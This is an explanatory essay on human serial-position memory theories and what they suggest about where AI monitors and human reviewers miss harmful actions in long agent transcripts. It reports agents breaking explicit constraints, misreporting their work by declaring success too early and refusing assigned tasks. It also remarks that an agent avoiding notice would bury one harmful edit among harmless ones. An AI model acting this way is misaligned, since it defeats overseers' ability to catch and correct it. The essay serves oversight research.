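# Human serial position theories and the parts of long agent transcripts that readers miss

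## Long agent transcripts, their readers and the serial position curve

The serial position effect is people's tendency to recall the first and last items of a series better than the items in the middle. Psychologists have studied it since Hermann Ebbinghaus tested his own memory on lists in the nineteenth century. Language models often show a similar pattern when they retrieve facts from a long input, and tend to do worst on facts in the middle.

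The likeness matters more now that language models also work as agents on long tasks with little supervision. An agent that spends hours on a programming job can leave a transcript as long as several books, and someone has to check it for harm and error. If readers tend to miss the middle, a harmful action is most likely to go unnoticed there. Psychologists have spent decades developing theories about how well people remember the middle of a list. Whether those theories also predict what readers miss in an agent's transcript depends on what it contains, who reads it and how.

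### What an agent leaves behind

An agent works in a loop. The model receives an instruction, writes some reasoning and calls a tool, such as a command to open a file or run a program. The surrounding software runs the call and appends the result to the text. The model then reads the extended text and produces the next step. A transcript is the full, ordered record of the instructions, reasoning, tool calls, tool results and messages in such a run. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines it similarly, as "the complete record of a trial", and gives "trace" and "trajectory" as other names for it.

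An agent's reasoning is sometimes unreadable. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two popular coding agents. The logs contain time-stamped user messages, tool calls and tool results, but the reasoning is encrypted, so a reader can see what the agent did but has to guess why.

Length is usually measured in tokens, the units of text a language model reads, which are on average somewhat shorter than a word. According to an Anthropic help page, 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages. Martin and Roger report in *Classifier Context Rot* that coding transcripts that need checking for dangerous behaviour often exceed 500,000 tokens, or about 1,250 pages by the same conversion. The tests that researchers had built for such checking rarely contained a transcript above 100,000 tokens. Runs on standard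 programming benchmarks can be shorter still, with a median of 36,000 tokens in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026).

Everyday sessions vary enormously in length. In the data of Zhu and colleagues, the median session has one request and 25 tool calls, while the longest one per cent have more than 1,400 calls. At the median step, Claude read back about 126,000 tokens of earlier history, and at one step in ten it read back more than 467,000. These figures measure the history in front of the model at a given step, not the length of whole transcripts, and long sessions contribute far more steps than short ones. This matters for oversight because, although most sessions are short, agents do much of their work deep inside long ones. An overseer who samples sessions at random will mostly read short transcripts and underestimate how hard the job is.

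The agent's own contributions to this text are brief, with a median of 214 tokens per step in the same data. The one command that matters may therefore be a single line between long stretches of file contents and program output.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from public software projects and found that agents typically begin by reading and searching, and only later change files and run build commands. The start of a transcript therefore differs from the rest in content as well as position. Any comparison of detection at the start and in the middle has to separate the effects of position and content.

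### Three readers and what each can miss

The agent is the transcript's most frequent reader, because the model processes the accumulated text at every step. It can still fail to follow a rule in that text. For example, a developer might write in the opening message that the agent must not touch the live database, and the agent might alter it three hundred tool calls later.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back. The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38% of the episodes, the most common failure. The researchers attributed only 4% of all episodes to lost context, meaning that the agent failed to carry an earlier decision or constraint forward. They attributed nearly three quarters of the broken constraints to the agent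 not following an instruction it had clearly received.

This finding is weaker evidence against forgetting as the main problem than it first appears. The instruction-following category collects cases that fit no other category, and could easily include those where a rule was still in the text but had too little influence on the model's output. A language model, GPT-5.4, assigned the labels, and it agreed with human experts on the cause in 72% of a test sample. Most of the sessions were also short, with a median of three to five user messages depending on the setting, so they provide little evidence about rules hundreds of thousands of tokens back.

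A monitor is a language model that reads a transcript and judges whether the agent did something harmful or forbidden. It can miss a harmful action and so fail to flag it. AI companies have come to rely on monitors as runs grow longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its existing tests had not caught, and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited access.

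Reviewers, the people who do the same job as monitors, rarely see everything. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a sequence of automated layers, including a model that reviews the agent's work and an agent that investigates, followed by human response. In such a system, a person may never see an action that the earlier layers miss.

People also read transcripts for reasons other than catching misconduct. In *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, covers 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises by agents built on nine different models. Many of the transcripts were as long as a novel. The institute wanted to know why agents failed, which a success rate cannot show, and it found some of the reasons in the transcripts. One agent, for example, had refused the task in 10%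 of its attempts.

The end of a transcript can mislead a reviewer who is looking for errors. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends its transcript by saying it has booked a flight, when the real test is whether the reservation exists in the database. Tang and colleagues found that agents misreported their own work in 23% of the study's episodes, often by declaring success too early. A reviewer who remembers the closing message best may therefore remember the least reliable part. "Overseer" here refers to both monitors and reviewers.

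### The curve in a word-list experiment

The standard demonstration of the human curve is an experiment that the psychologist Bennet Murdock published in 1962. Six groups of people studied lists of 10 to 40 common English words, chosen at random, at a rate of one word every second or every two seconds. After each list, they reported as many words as they could in any order, a task called free recall. Murdock then plotted how often people recalled a word against its place in the list, which is called a serial position curve.

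In every group the curve was high at both ends. The primacy effect, which is better performance on items near the start than on those in the middle, covered roughly the first four words. The recency effect, the same advantage for items near the end, was larger and covered roughly the last eight words.

In the 40-word list, 12 words had an advantage and 28 did not. If the favoured stretches at the start and end stayed the same size in a transcript of 1,400 tool calls, nearly the whole transcript would be middle. Theories of the curve disagree on whether these stretches stay the same size or grow with the length of the series, which makes a large difference to anyone reviewing long transcripts.

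Murdock put the words in random order, so only position could explain why people recalled the fourth word more often than the fourteenth. Real transcripts aren't randomly ordered, so the content of a passage could also explain why readers miss it.

### How a transformer reads

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens and produces new text one token at a time. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens for the company's current models. Instructions, messages, tool results and the model's own output all count toward it. Earlier turns stay in the window in full, though some older models drop the reasoning from previous turns. When a run comes close to the limit, the software can replace older text with a summary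 so that the run can continue. This is called compaction. Zhu and colleagues found at least one compaction in about 10% of sessions.

Inside the window, the model draws on earlier text by means of attention weights, the numbers that set how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. The model first computes a score for every available token, which measures how well that token matches the current one in a sense the model acquired in training. It then turns the scores into weights. With *n* tokens available and scores $s_1$ to $s_n$, the weight of token *j* is

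$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_n}}$$

The weights are all positive and add up to one. A model makes this calculation many times for each token, with different scores each time, and combines the results.

Every token in the window of a long transcript remains available, and the attention formula has no term for age, so tokens don't lose weight merely because time has passed. Position can affect the weights only through the scores and what the model learned in training. But all the tokens share a fixed total weight. If one token matters and all the others have equal, lower scores, its score must be about 7 higher than theirs to take half of the total weight from a thousand of them, and about 13 higher with half a million. A warning that gets much of the weight in a short transcript can therefore get very little in a long one, even though its full text is still in the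 window.

### Recalling a list and searching a text

Murdock's participants no longer had the list when they tried to recall it, so when they failed to report a word, the failure lay in their memory. A monitor that misses a command still has it in its context window when it gives a verdict, provided the whole transcript fits. A reviewer has the transcript on a screen and can scroll back or search for a word. Anthropic calls the context window a "working memory" for the model, a natural phrase that blurs the difference between forgetting an item and missing one that is still available.

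The acting agent is an intermediate case. It has the whole text until the first compaction, and afterwards it has a summary of the older part. If the summary omits a rule, that rule is no longer in the agent's context, just as a forgotten word is no longer available to a person recalling a list. Reviewers are intermediate in a different way. They can look up any passage, but only if they suspect it is worth checking, and by the end of a thousand pages they judge the run largely from memory. They may therefore miss an error because they never looked at the passage or because they read it and forgot it.

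So similar curves can have different causes, as the study by Tang and colleagues illustrates. Before giving the sessions to GPT-5.4, they shortened every long agent turn by keeping equal stretches from its beginning and end, down to 500 characters per turn in very long sessions. This was a sensible way to save space, and they kept the developers' messages whole. But if someone had planted errors at random points in those long turns before this step and counted how many GPT-5.4 found, the results would have formed a serial position curve, high at both ends and zero in the middle, because the code had removed the middle.

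Three questions about the comparison therefore need separate answers. The first is whether agents, monitors and reviewers do worse in the middle of a transcript than at both ends. The clean way to find out is to follow Murdock and put the same rule or harmful action at different positions while holding everything else constant. A survey of naturally occurring failures won't settle it, because agents do different things at different stages of a run.

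If the curves for models and human reviewers have the same shape, that alone does not show whether the same kind of process produces both. The relevant evidence is about attention weights and training for models, and about where people look and what they retain for reviewers.

The last test is whether the theories predict what happens when conditions change. In free recall, 15 to 30 seconds of mental arithmetic between the list and the test can eliminate the recency effect, and slower presentation strengthens primacy. A theory that carries over to transcripts should predict what will happen when an agent does another 300,000 tokens of harmless work after a harmful action, when that work closely resembles the action, or when headings divide the text. This is the hardest of the three tests and the most useful, since developers can change the length and layout of what an overseer reads. Researchers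 have begun to run such experiments on monitors. No study found so far tests a fitted memory model on people reviewing agent transcripts, so the case for human reviewers must rest on evidence from related tasks.

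## What human memory theories say about position in a list

Psychologists have four main explanations for the serial position curve. In the oldest, people draw on two memory stores, one short-term and one long-term. In retrieved-context theory, people link each item to a mental context that drifts as the list goes on. In temporal distinctiveness theory, recall depends on telling moments apart, and in the rational account, it depends on how likely a person is to need each memory. All four predict a curve that is high at both ends, so researchers try to distinguish between them by changing the length of the list, its pace or what happens before the test. Four experiments between 1962 and 1974 produced many of the findings that any theory has to explain.

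### The word-list experiments

Murdock's 1962 experiment varied the length of the word lists and the pace of presentation. Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)* lists the sizes of the six groups, 103 people in all. In *The Atkinson-Shiffrin model is ill-defined…*, Tarnow calculated how many words each group recalled and how many times more often people recalled the first word than the worst-recalled middle word.

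| Words in list | Seconds per word | People | Words recalled | Share of list | First word's recall divided by the lowest in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 18 | 6.4 | 64% | 1.5 |
| 15 | 2 | 19 | 8.2 | 55% | 1.7 |
| 20 | 2 | 15 | 8.4 | 42% | 2.4 |
| 20 | 1 | 16 | 6.8 | 34% | 3.3 |
| 30 | 1 | 19 | 8.5 | 28% | 2.9 |
| 40 | 1 | 16 | 8.1 | 20% | 3.5 |

People recalled between six and nine words whether the list had 10 or 40. At one second per word, doubling the list from 20 words to 40 added only 1.3 words to the number recalled.

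In the two groups with 20-word lists, people recalled about a word and a half more when each word had an extra second. Cortis Mack, Harding and colleagues (2018) review this literature in *RECAPP-XPR* and report that pace affects recall of the early and middle words but has little or no effect on the last few. Whether slower presentation strengthens primacy depends on the measure. It raises recall of the first words, but in Murdock's data it raised recall of the middle words by a larger proportion, so the ratio of first-word to middle-word recall fell from 3.3 to 2.4.

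In *An Analysis of Rehearsal Processes in Free Recall*, Rundus (1970) tape-recorded people rehearsing aloud as they studied lists of words. (A journal article with the same title followed in 1971.) Twenty-five students saw lists of 20 nouns on cards, five seconds per card, and repeated any words they liked from the list so far. They kept going back to the beginning, rehearsing the first word during 7.5 of the 20 intervals on average, a word from the middle during about 2.3, and the last word during one.

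The more often students rehearsed a word, the more likely they were to recall it. They recalled words from the first four positions no better than middle words they had rehearsed equally often, which suggests that extra rehearsal produced the primacy effect. This is a correlation, and some words may be both easier to repeat and easier to remember. But Rundus also reports an experiment with Fischler and Atkinson in which students could repeat only the word on display. The primacy effect shrank sharply, while the recency effect stayed the same. A slight primacy effect remained, so rehearsal isn't its only cause.

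The tapes also showed that recall depended on which words students had in mind when the list ended. Students recalled 96% of the words they were rehearsing during the final interval, wherever in the list those words had first appeared.

Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz had already tested that idea in 1966. They gave 46 soldiers 15-word lists and asked for recall either at once or after 10 or 30 seconds of counting aloud. Thirty seconds of counting removed the recency effect and left the rest of the curve almost unchanged. In a companion experiment, presenting the words more slowly improved recall of the early and middle words but not the last ones. *The Primacy Effect in Short Term Memory* reports the same pattern in a later test, where list length affected the early part of the curve and delay affected only the late part. These separate effects suggest that two mechanisms produce the curve.

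In a 1974 study, Robert Bjork and William Whitten had people do distracting arithmetic before and after every item in a list, including the last. People still recalled items near the beginning and end better than those in the middle. Earlier experiments had suggested that the arithmetic would remove both advantages, by preventing rehearsal between items and clearing the most recent ones from mind. Bjork and Whitten concluded that the two-store explanation was "certainly incomplete, if not wrong".

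Poltrock and MacLeod (1977), in *Primacy and Recency in the Continuous Distractor Paradigm*, found that this long-term recency does not always appear. In their first experiment, 60 students studied ten-word lists with 15 seconds of backward counting around each word. The experimenters tested only half the lists and found no recency. In a second experiment they tested every list, and recency appeared. They interpreted this recency as a retrieval strategy that people develop when they know a test is coming.

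The kind of test mattered too. Half the students had to recognise the studied words among new ones instead of recalling them, and for them neither end of the list had the usual advantage, apart from a slight rise toward the end. The word-list curve is therefore a better guide to what a reviewer will remember when writing a verdict from memory, which requires recall, than when scrolling back to a passage, which requires only recognition.

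Cortis Mack and colleagues tested much longer gaps. They sent eight words to people's phones, one an hour, and tested recall an hour after the last. They ran the study with 76 people through their own application and with 197 through Snapchat. Both versions showed primacy and recency, which a memory store lasting seconds can't explain at this timescale. The curve may flatten with practice, however. In an earlier study by the same group, 40 people did a similar task with a new list every day. On the first day they recalled 89% of first words, 46% of fifth words and 68% of last words. Averaged over ten days, the figures were 67%, 53% and 62%. Someone who reviews similar transcripts every day may therefore have a flatter curve than someone who reviews one.

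### Two memory stores

Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin published the best-known two-store model in 1968. In it, a person keeps a few items active in a short-term store by rehearsing them, and each item has a chance of leaving a lasting copy in a long-term store while it is there. Tarnow's simplified version makes the steps easy to follow:

1. The rehearsal buffer starts empty and has room for four words.
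2. Every new word enters. Once the buffer is full, each newcomer pushes out one of the four at random.
3. For every second that a word spends in the buffer, it has a small, fixed chance of leaving a copy in the long-term store.
4. At the test, the person recalls the words still in the buffer and those with a lasting copy.

The second step explains recency. When the list ends, the last word is certainly in the buffer, the word before it has a 75% chance of being there, and the one before that has a 56% chance. Counting aloud fills the buffer with numbers and pushes the words out, which explains the loss of recency that Glanzer and Cunitz saw.

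Primacy follows because the buffer starts empty. A word from the middle of a long list stays for four presentations on average. The first word can't be displaced until the fifth arrives, so it stays for seven on average, the second for six and the third for five. These predictions are close to Rundus's tapes for the start of the list, where students rehearsed the first four words during 7.5, 6.3, 5.4 and 4.5 intervals. The match is poor in the middle, where students dropped words after two or three intervals rather than four. To explain why longer lists hurt recall, Atkinson and Shiffrin add that a search of the long-term store is more likely to miss a given word when the store holds more words.

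Tarnow's version, with one adjustable number, fits the curve for Murdock's ten-word lists almost perfectly, but it does worse on results it wasn't fitted to. For the two groups with 20-word lists, it predicts that people recall the first word about 1.8 times as often as the least-recalled middle word at either pace, but the actual ratios are 2.4 and 3.3. It also predicts that people who begin with the last word recall the most in total, but they recalled the least.

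Ward and Beaman (2024), in *The Working Memory Model…*, describe experiments that raise a further problem for the idea that a short-term store holds the last few words of a list. People held six digits in mind while learning a 16-word list. If the digits and the last few words had shared one small store, recency should have dropped sharply, but it was unaffected.

Textbooks sometimes say that such findings refuted the model. Wixted (2023) objects that they present only its simplest version, and that the 1968 chapter contains a much broader theory. *Short-Term Memory and Long-Term Memory are Still Different* (2017) argues that long-term memory can't be switched off during a short-term task. On this view, recency with one word an hour shows that recency has a second source, but a short-term store could still contribute over seconds. Several current theories assume both sources.

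### Retrieved-context theory

In 2002, Marc Howard and Michael Kahana instead explained recency with a single process. They assumed that people store an item together with the mental context in which they met it, and later use their current context as a cue. Context changes slowly, so the current context best matches the contexts stored with recent items. *A Retrieved Context Model of Serial Recall and Free Recall* (Lohnas, 2024) presents a recent version of the theory.

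The model represents context as a list of numbers, $t$. When item $i$ arrives, the context becomes

$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta\, t^{IN}_i$$

Here $t^{IN}_i$ is whatever the new item brings to mind, $\beta$ sets how strongly it changes the context, and $\rho$ shrinks the old context to keep the length of $t$ at one. If each new item is unrelated to everything before it, $\rho = \sqrt{1-\beta^2}$, so a $\beta$ of 0.6 gives a $\rho$ of 0.8.

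The model links each item to the context that was in place just before it appeared. At the test, an item's activation, $a_i$, depends on how well that stored context matches the present one. With $\rho$ at 0.8, and leaving out every other influence, the match is 0.80 for the last item, 0.64 for the one before, then 0.51 and 0.41. The chance of recalling item $i$ next is

$$P(i) = \frac{a_i^{\tau}}{a_1^{\tau} + a_2^{\tau} + \dots + a_n^{\tau}}$$

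where a larger $\tau$ gives the strongest items a bigger share. Recency falls out directly.

Suppose that counting aloud changes the context as much as ten more words would. The matches for the last two items fall to 0.086 and 0.069, and the last item's lead drops from 0.16 to under 0.02. Whether recency disappears then depends on the rule for choosing an item. Howard and Kahana's original rule used the differences between activations, so the tiny lead means almost no recency. The rule above uses ratios, and the last item is still 1.25 times as active as the one before, so on these numbers alone recency would survive. Two versions of retrieved-context theory can therefore make different predictions about one of the most basic facts in the field, so anyone who cites a prediction from the theory has to specify which version they mean.

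Both rules account for Bjork and Whitten's result. If the same distraction also separates the words from each other, the matches for the last two become 0.086 and 0.007. The last word again matches much better than the earlier words, because the distraction has pushed them even further away.

The theory's most distinctive claim is that after recalling an item, people tend to recall one of its neighbours next, moving forward in the list more often than backward. Recalling an item brings back the context stored with it, which resembles the contexts of its neighbours on both sides. The theory explains the forward preference by the item's own content, which also becomes part of the context and was present when the following item appeared but not when the preceding one did. People show both tendencies in ordinary free recall, and they also did when words were presented one per hour.

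Primacy is the weak spot. Lohnas multiplies the learning of item $i$ by

$$\phi_i = \phi_s e^{-\phi_d (i-1)} + 1$$

With $\phi_s$ at 2 and $\phi_d$ at 1, the first item gets three times the normal learning, the second 1.7 times and the fifth hardly more than normal. Lohnas justifies the term by saying that people encode early items more efficiently. That may be true, but the term builds primacy into the model without explaining it.

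The model also covers lists divided into groups. Lohnas marks the start of a new group with a disruption that shifts the context without presenting a word. This weakens links across the boundary, while links within a group stay strong. A heading in a transcript, or an agent's move from reading files to changing them, could have the same effect on a human reader.

### Temporal distinctiveness

Gordon Brown, Ian Neath and Nick Chater proposed the SIMPLE (scale-independent memory, perception and learning) model in 2007. In this model, an item is easy to recall if, at the time of the test, the moment it was presented stands out from those of its neighbours. The analogy is a row of telephone poles running into the distance, where the near poles look well separated and the far ones merge.

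Call the time since a person last saw an item its age. The similarity of two items is the smaller age divided by the larger, raised to a power $c$, and an item's distinctiveness is one divided by the sum of its similarities to every item, including itself:

$$s_{ij} = \left(\frac{\text{smaller age}}{\text{larger age}}\right)^{c} \qquad D_i = \frac{1}{s_{i1} + s_{i2} + \dots + s_{in}}$$

If five items were last seen 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 seconds ago and $c$ is 1, the similarities for the middle item are 3/5, 3/4, 1, 2/3 and 1/3. These add up to 3.35, so its distinctiveness is 0.30. For the last item, the similarities are 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, which add up to 2.28, so its distinctiveness is 0.44. The table shows the distinctiveness of all five items when the test comes ten seconds later, and when both the delay and the gaps between items last ten seconds.

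| Ages at the test, in seconds | First item | Second | Middle | Fourth | Last item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.333 | 0.303 | 0.299 | 0.326 | 0.438 |
| 15, 14, 13, 12, 11 | 0.231 | 0.222 | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.234 |
| 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 | 0.333 | 0.303 | 0.299 | 0.326 | 0.438 |

After ten seconds, the last item's advantage over the middle one almost disappears. If the gaps between items grow in proportion to the delay, the original curve returns exactly, because the formula uses only the ratios of the items' ages. SIMPLE accounts for the results of both Glanzer and Cunitz and Bjork and Whitten without a second memory store. It also predicts the recency effect that Cortis Mack and colleagues found with words presented hourly.

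The formula also reproduces the effect of list length, most clearly with a larger $c$. With $c$ at 2 and items one second apart, lengthening the list from five items to ten lowers the first item's distinctiveness from 0.45 to 0.26 but the last item's only from 0.68 to 0.65, because the added items crowd the distant past much more than the last second.

The model produces a small primacy effect even without rehearsal, because the first item has neighbours on only one side. In the five-item example, the first item leads the middle one by about a tenth, while Murdock's participants recalled the first word 1.5 to 3.5 times as often as the worst middle word. Rehearsal can account for part of the difference, because a word that someone repeated two seconds ago counts as two seconds old in the model.

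In SIMPLE, isolation in time should make an item easier to remember anywhere in the series. When five items are 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 seconds old, the middle one scores 0.30. If its neighbours are further away in time, with ages of 25, 24, 15, 6 and 5 seconds, it scores 0.34. SIMPLE assumes that surrounding events can only compete with the one a person is looking for. *Context and meter enhance long-range planning in music performance* disputes this and defends the range model of music performance, in which more surrounding context makes an event easier to retrieve. Random words have no useful context, so they favour SIMPLE. The steps of an agent's run depend on each other much as notes in a melody do, which could favour the range model.

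*Memory for spatio-temporal contextual details during the retrieval of naturalistic episodes* notes that SIMPLE can separate events along other dimensions as well as time. It also reports that the model accounted for how long people took to retrieve events from a real-world setting, from virtual reality and from a series of unrelated trials.

### The rational account

John Anderson and colleagues argued that memory favours recent things because people are more likely to need them again. If searching memory takes effort, an efficient system makes the items a person will probably need the easiest to reach. In 1991 Anderson and Lael Schooler measured how the chance of needing an item changes with time, using three records of everyday language: newspaper headlines, speech to young children and Anderson's own email. The longer a word or correspondent had been absent, the less likely it was to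 appear next. The chance fell steeply at first and then more slowly, much like a forgetting curve.

Primacy needs a different explanation, because the first item on a list is the oldest. In *Optimal Policies for Free Recall*, Qiong Zhang, Thomas Griffiths and Kenneth Norman assumed the mechanisms of retrieved-context theory and worked out what order of recall would retrieve the most items. The best policy was to start at the beginning and work forward. Each recalled item is a strong cue for the next, so recall that starts at the first item can continue through the whole list, while recall that starts near the end soon runs out of items.

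People roughly follow this efficient strategy with short lists. Ward and Beaman report that someone who sees four words and may recall them in any order tends to repeat them in the original order. With much longer lists, people find it hard to start with the first word and start with one of the last four instead. The curve then has more recency and less primacy. The strategy seems to depend on being able to reach the start of the list, which reviewers could always do because the first page of a transcript is one click away.

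The rational account also implies that memory is poorly matched to the reviewer's job. Old information usually matters less in conversation and correspondence, so a memory system tuned to everyday need would make a backup deletion at step 40 harder to recall than one at step 1,400, even though both matter equally in a safety review.

### Items unlike their surroundings

An item's contrast with the rest of a list can affect how well people remember it more than its position does. In 1933 Hedwig von Restorff showed that people remember an item better when it differs from the others, such as a number in a list of syllables. Psychologists call this the isolation effect, or von Restorff effect.

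Rundus tested how well people remember words that stand out in a list. Fifteen students studied 20-word lists in which up to three words, always between positions 5 and 16, were red instead of black. In lists with one red word, students recalled it 72% of the time and the black words 45% of the time. They also rehearsed the red word more, 6.5 times compared with 4.1. But Rundus had told them to be sure to remember any red words, so the experiment can't separate the effect of contrast from the effect of the instruction.

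A single red word seems to have lowered recall of the black words by 17 percentage points, from 62% in lists with no red word. The true drop is probably smaller, because only 25 lists had no red word, and students in Rundus's first experiment recalled about 56% of similar all-black lists. Still, recall of the whole list was lowest when the red word came near the middle, which fits Rundus's explanation that it disrupted how students were organising the list. Students recalled the black words right next to the red one better than those further away.

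SIMPLE explains why an item in a different colour is remembered better, but it wrongly predicts the effect on the other items. Suppose the middle item's colour halves its similarity to each of the other four in the five-item example. Its distinctiveness then rises from 0.30 to 0.46, almost equal to the last item's. The other items should also improve slightly, because each now has one fewer close competitor, but recall of Rundus's black words got worse.

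McDaniel and Bugg (2008), in *Instability in memory phenomena*, better explain the cost. They reviewed experiments on unusual, bizarre or laboriously studied items and found that people reliably remember such items better than ordinary ones when both are in the same list. When the whole list is unusual, the advantage often disappears or reverses. They propose that people attend more to an unusual item itself and less to its place in the order, and that free recall relies on both kinds of information.

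### Six predictions for a transcript

If the theories carry over to transcripts, and to human reviewers first of all, the following should hold.

1. **Filler after the end removes recency.** Two-store theory and SIMPLE both predict this, as does retrieved-context theory in its original form. A reviewer should easily remember a harmful command in the last few steps if the run stops there, and lose that advantage if the agent goes on to run tests, tidy files and write a long summary. The theories differ on what counts as filler. In the two-store model the extra steps have to occupy the reader's mind, while in SIMPLE it is enough for time to pass.

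2. **Spacing relative to delay sets the curve.** This is SIMPLE's central claim, and retrieved-context theory makes a looser version of it. Two suspicious commands ten steps apart should be easy to tell apart just after reading them and hard to tell apart a thousand steps later. Reading more slowly shouldn't help if the verdict comes proportionally later. The simplest two-store model predicts no recency at all once the delay is long enough to empty the buffer.

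3. **A longer list hurts early and middle items but hardly the last few.** Two-store theory predicts this because the buffer has a fixed size, and SIMPLE because new items mostly crowd the old ones. What it means for a transcript depends on what a reader treats as one item. If it is a tool call, about the last eight calls keep their advantage whether the run has 100 calls or 1,400. If readers remember a run as a dozen phases, the favoured stretch could cover hundreds of calls. None of the theories settles this, so an experiment would have to vary the number of calls and the number of phases separately.

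4. **Primacy depends on rehearsal.** This comes from two-store theory. SIMPLE expects a little primacy without rehearsal, and the rational account attributes primacy to the order of recall. A reviewer who reads the opening rules once should remember them not much better than anything else, whereas one who checks each step against them is rehearsing them. Language models don't silently repeat earlier text to themselves between steps, so if a monitor does better on the start of a transcript, the cause must be something else. An agent that restates a rule in its reasoning does add a fresh copy, which is the nearest thing to rehearsal in a transcript.

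5. **Recalling one item brings up its neighbours, above all the next one.** Retrieved-context theory makes this prediction most directly, and researchers have fitted such models to transformer components with a similar forward preference. A reviewer who remembers a suspicious command should find it easier to recall what the agent did next than what led up to it. That is awkward for an investigation, because the cause, perhaps a misleading instruction in a file the agent had just read, comes before the command.

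6. **An item unlike its surroundings is recalled well anywhere.** SIMPLE predicts this once it includes dimensions other than time, and two-store theory can explain it through extra rehearsal. A command to delete a database should stand out among a thousand file edits, even in the exact middle. One harmful edit among a thousand harmless ones should not, and an agent trying to avoid notice has every reason to choose the edit. Highlighting suspicious lines for a reviewer could restore the contrast, but McDaniel and Bugg's review suggests that it would work only while highlighted lines are rare. Rundus's black words suggest that the reviewer might remember less of everything else.

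## How well language models retrieve facts from different positions

The six predictions come from experiments on people, but language models are easier to test. A researcher can put one fact in a long input and ask the model about it, then move the fact and ask again, keeping everything else the same. But finding a fact on request is easier than judging a transcript, because the question tells the model what to look for.

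### The lost-in-the-middle experiments

The lost-in-the-middle effect takes its name from an experiment in *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and that a Wikipedia paragraph answers. For each question, they assembled 10, 20 or 30 passages of up to 100 tokens. One passage contained the answer, and the others were the ones that a search system rated most relevant among those without it. The model read the passages and then the question, and its reply counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer. The researchers repeated the test with the answer passage in different positions. The table shows accuracy with 20 passages, roughly 3,000 tokens in all.

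| Model | Answer in first passage | Fifth | Tenth | Fifteenth | Last | No passages given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 56.1% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 48.3% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 31.5% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The best-known curve comes from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. When the answer was in the tenth passage, the model did slightly worse than when it had no passages and had to rely on its training. The same failure would do more damage with a transcript, because a model can't know from its training what an agent did at step 700.

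The other curves are less pronounced. Claude-1.3's accuracy varied by only about four points, and LongChat-13B had a clear primacy effect but did no better on the last passage than on the tenth. Even GPT-3.5-Turbo's curve differs from the human one. Its advantage at the start was more than twice its advantage at the end, while Murdock's participants showed a stronger recency effect than primacy effect.

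When the number of passages rose from 10 to 30, the worst middle score of the long-window version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 61.0% to 50.5%. The score for the last passage hardly changed, from 62.5% to 63.7%, as the human theories predict. But the score for the first passage fell only from 76.9% to 73.4%, although the theories predict that a longer list lowers recall of early items too.

Liu and colleagues also tested retrieval of meaningless text by giving the models up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and asking for the partner of one of them. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every position, while the long-window GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% at its worst. When they stated the wanted identifier before the pairs as well as after them, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 100%. The same change did little for the Wikipedia questions, so telling a model in advance what to look for helps most when it can match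 an exact string.

Liu and colleagues compared their curve with the human serial position effect and called the similarity "perhaps surprising", because a transformer can in principle retrieve any token in its input.

### Early comparisons with human memory

In *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, Romuald Janik (2023) used a test closer to a word list. Janik gave GPT-J, a small open model, up to 20 facts such as "Paul has a guitar", then a few sentences of unrelated text, and then an unfinished sentence about one of the people. Recall was high at both ends of the list. As the list grew, recall of the first two or three facts and the last one or two stayed about the same, so the number of well-recalled facts at each end did not change with list length. However, 20 facts is a very short list to extrapolate from.

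Janik also tested what happens when more text follows the list. Repeating "Humpty Dumpty" many times lowered recall gradually. Ten new facts about the same people lowered it much more and removed the recency effect. In people, half a minute of counting aloud is enough to remove the recency effect. If the GPT-J results generalize, a reader is less likely to overlook a harmful command near the end of a transcript when cleanup follows it than when fifty similar commands do.

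Not every transformer shows a U-shaped curve. In Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, every model Janik tested showed primacy, but only some showed recency, and the smallest did not. Liu and colleagues found the reverse in the Llama 2 family, where the smallest models favoured the end and only the larger ones also favoured the start.

In *Serial Position Effects of Large Language Models*, Guo and Vosoughi (2024) studied preference instead of retrieval. They had 13 models choose a label from a shuffled list or summarise a shuffled set of news articles. They counted a primacy effect when the first third of the list received more than 40% of the choices, or more than 40% on a similar measure for summaries. They found this effect in 73 of 104 combinations of model and task. Recency was weaker. It was clear in summaries of five articles but fell below their threshold with 20 articles.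 These results are more relevant to which events a monitor would include in a summary than to whether it can find a particular event.

People judging a series of evidence can favour its start or its end, depending partly on whether they update their opinion along the way or only after seeing all of it. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths later tested whether timing affects models the same way in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*. They found that many models diverged from people, which counts against the analogy.

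### How full the context window is

By 2025 the evidence on models conflicted. Studies with inputs of a few thousand tokens kept finding a dip in the middle, and some with much longer inputs did not. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suggested that what matters is how much of the context window the input fills:

$$L_{rel} = \frac{\text{tokens in the input}}{\text{tokens in the context window}}$$

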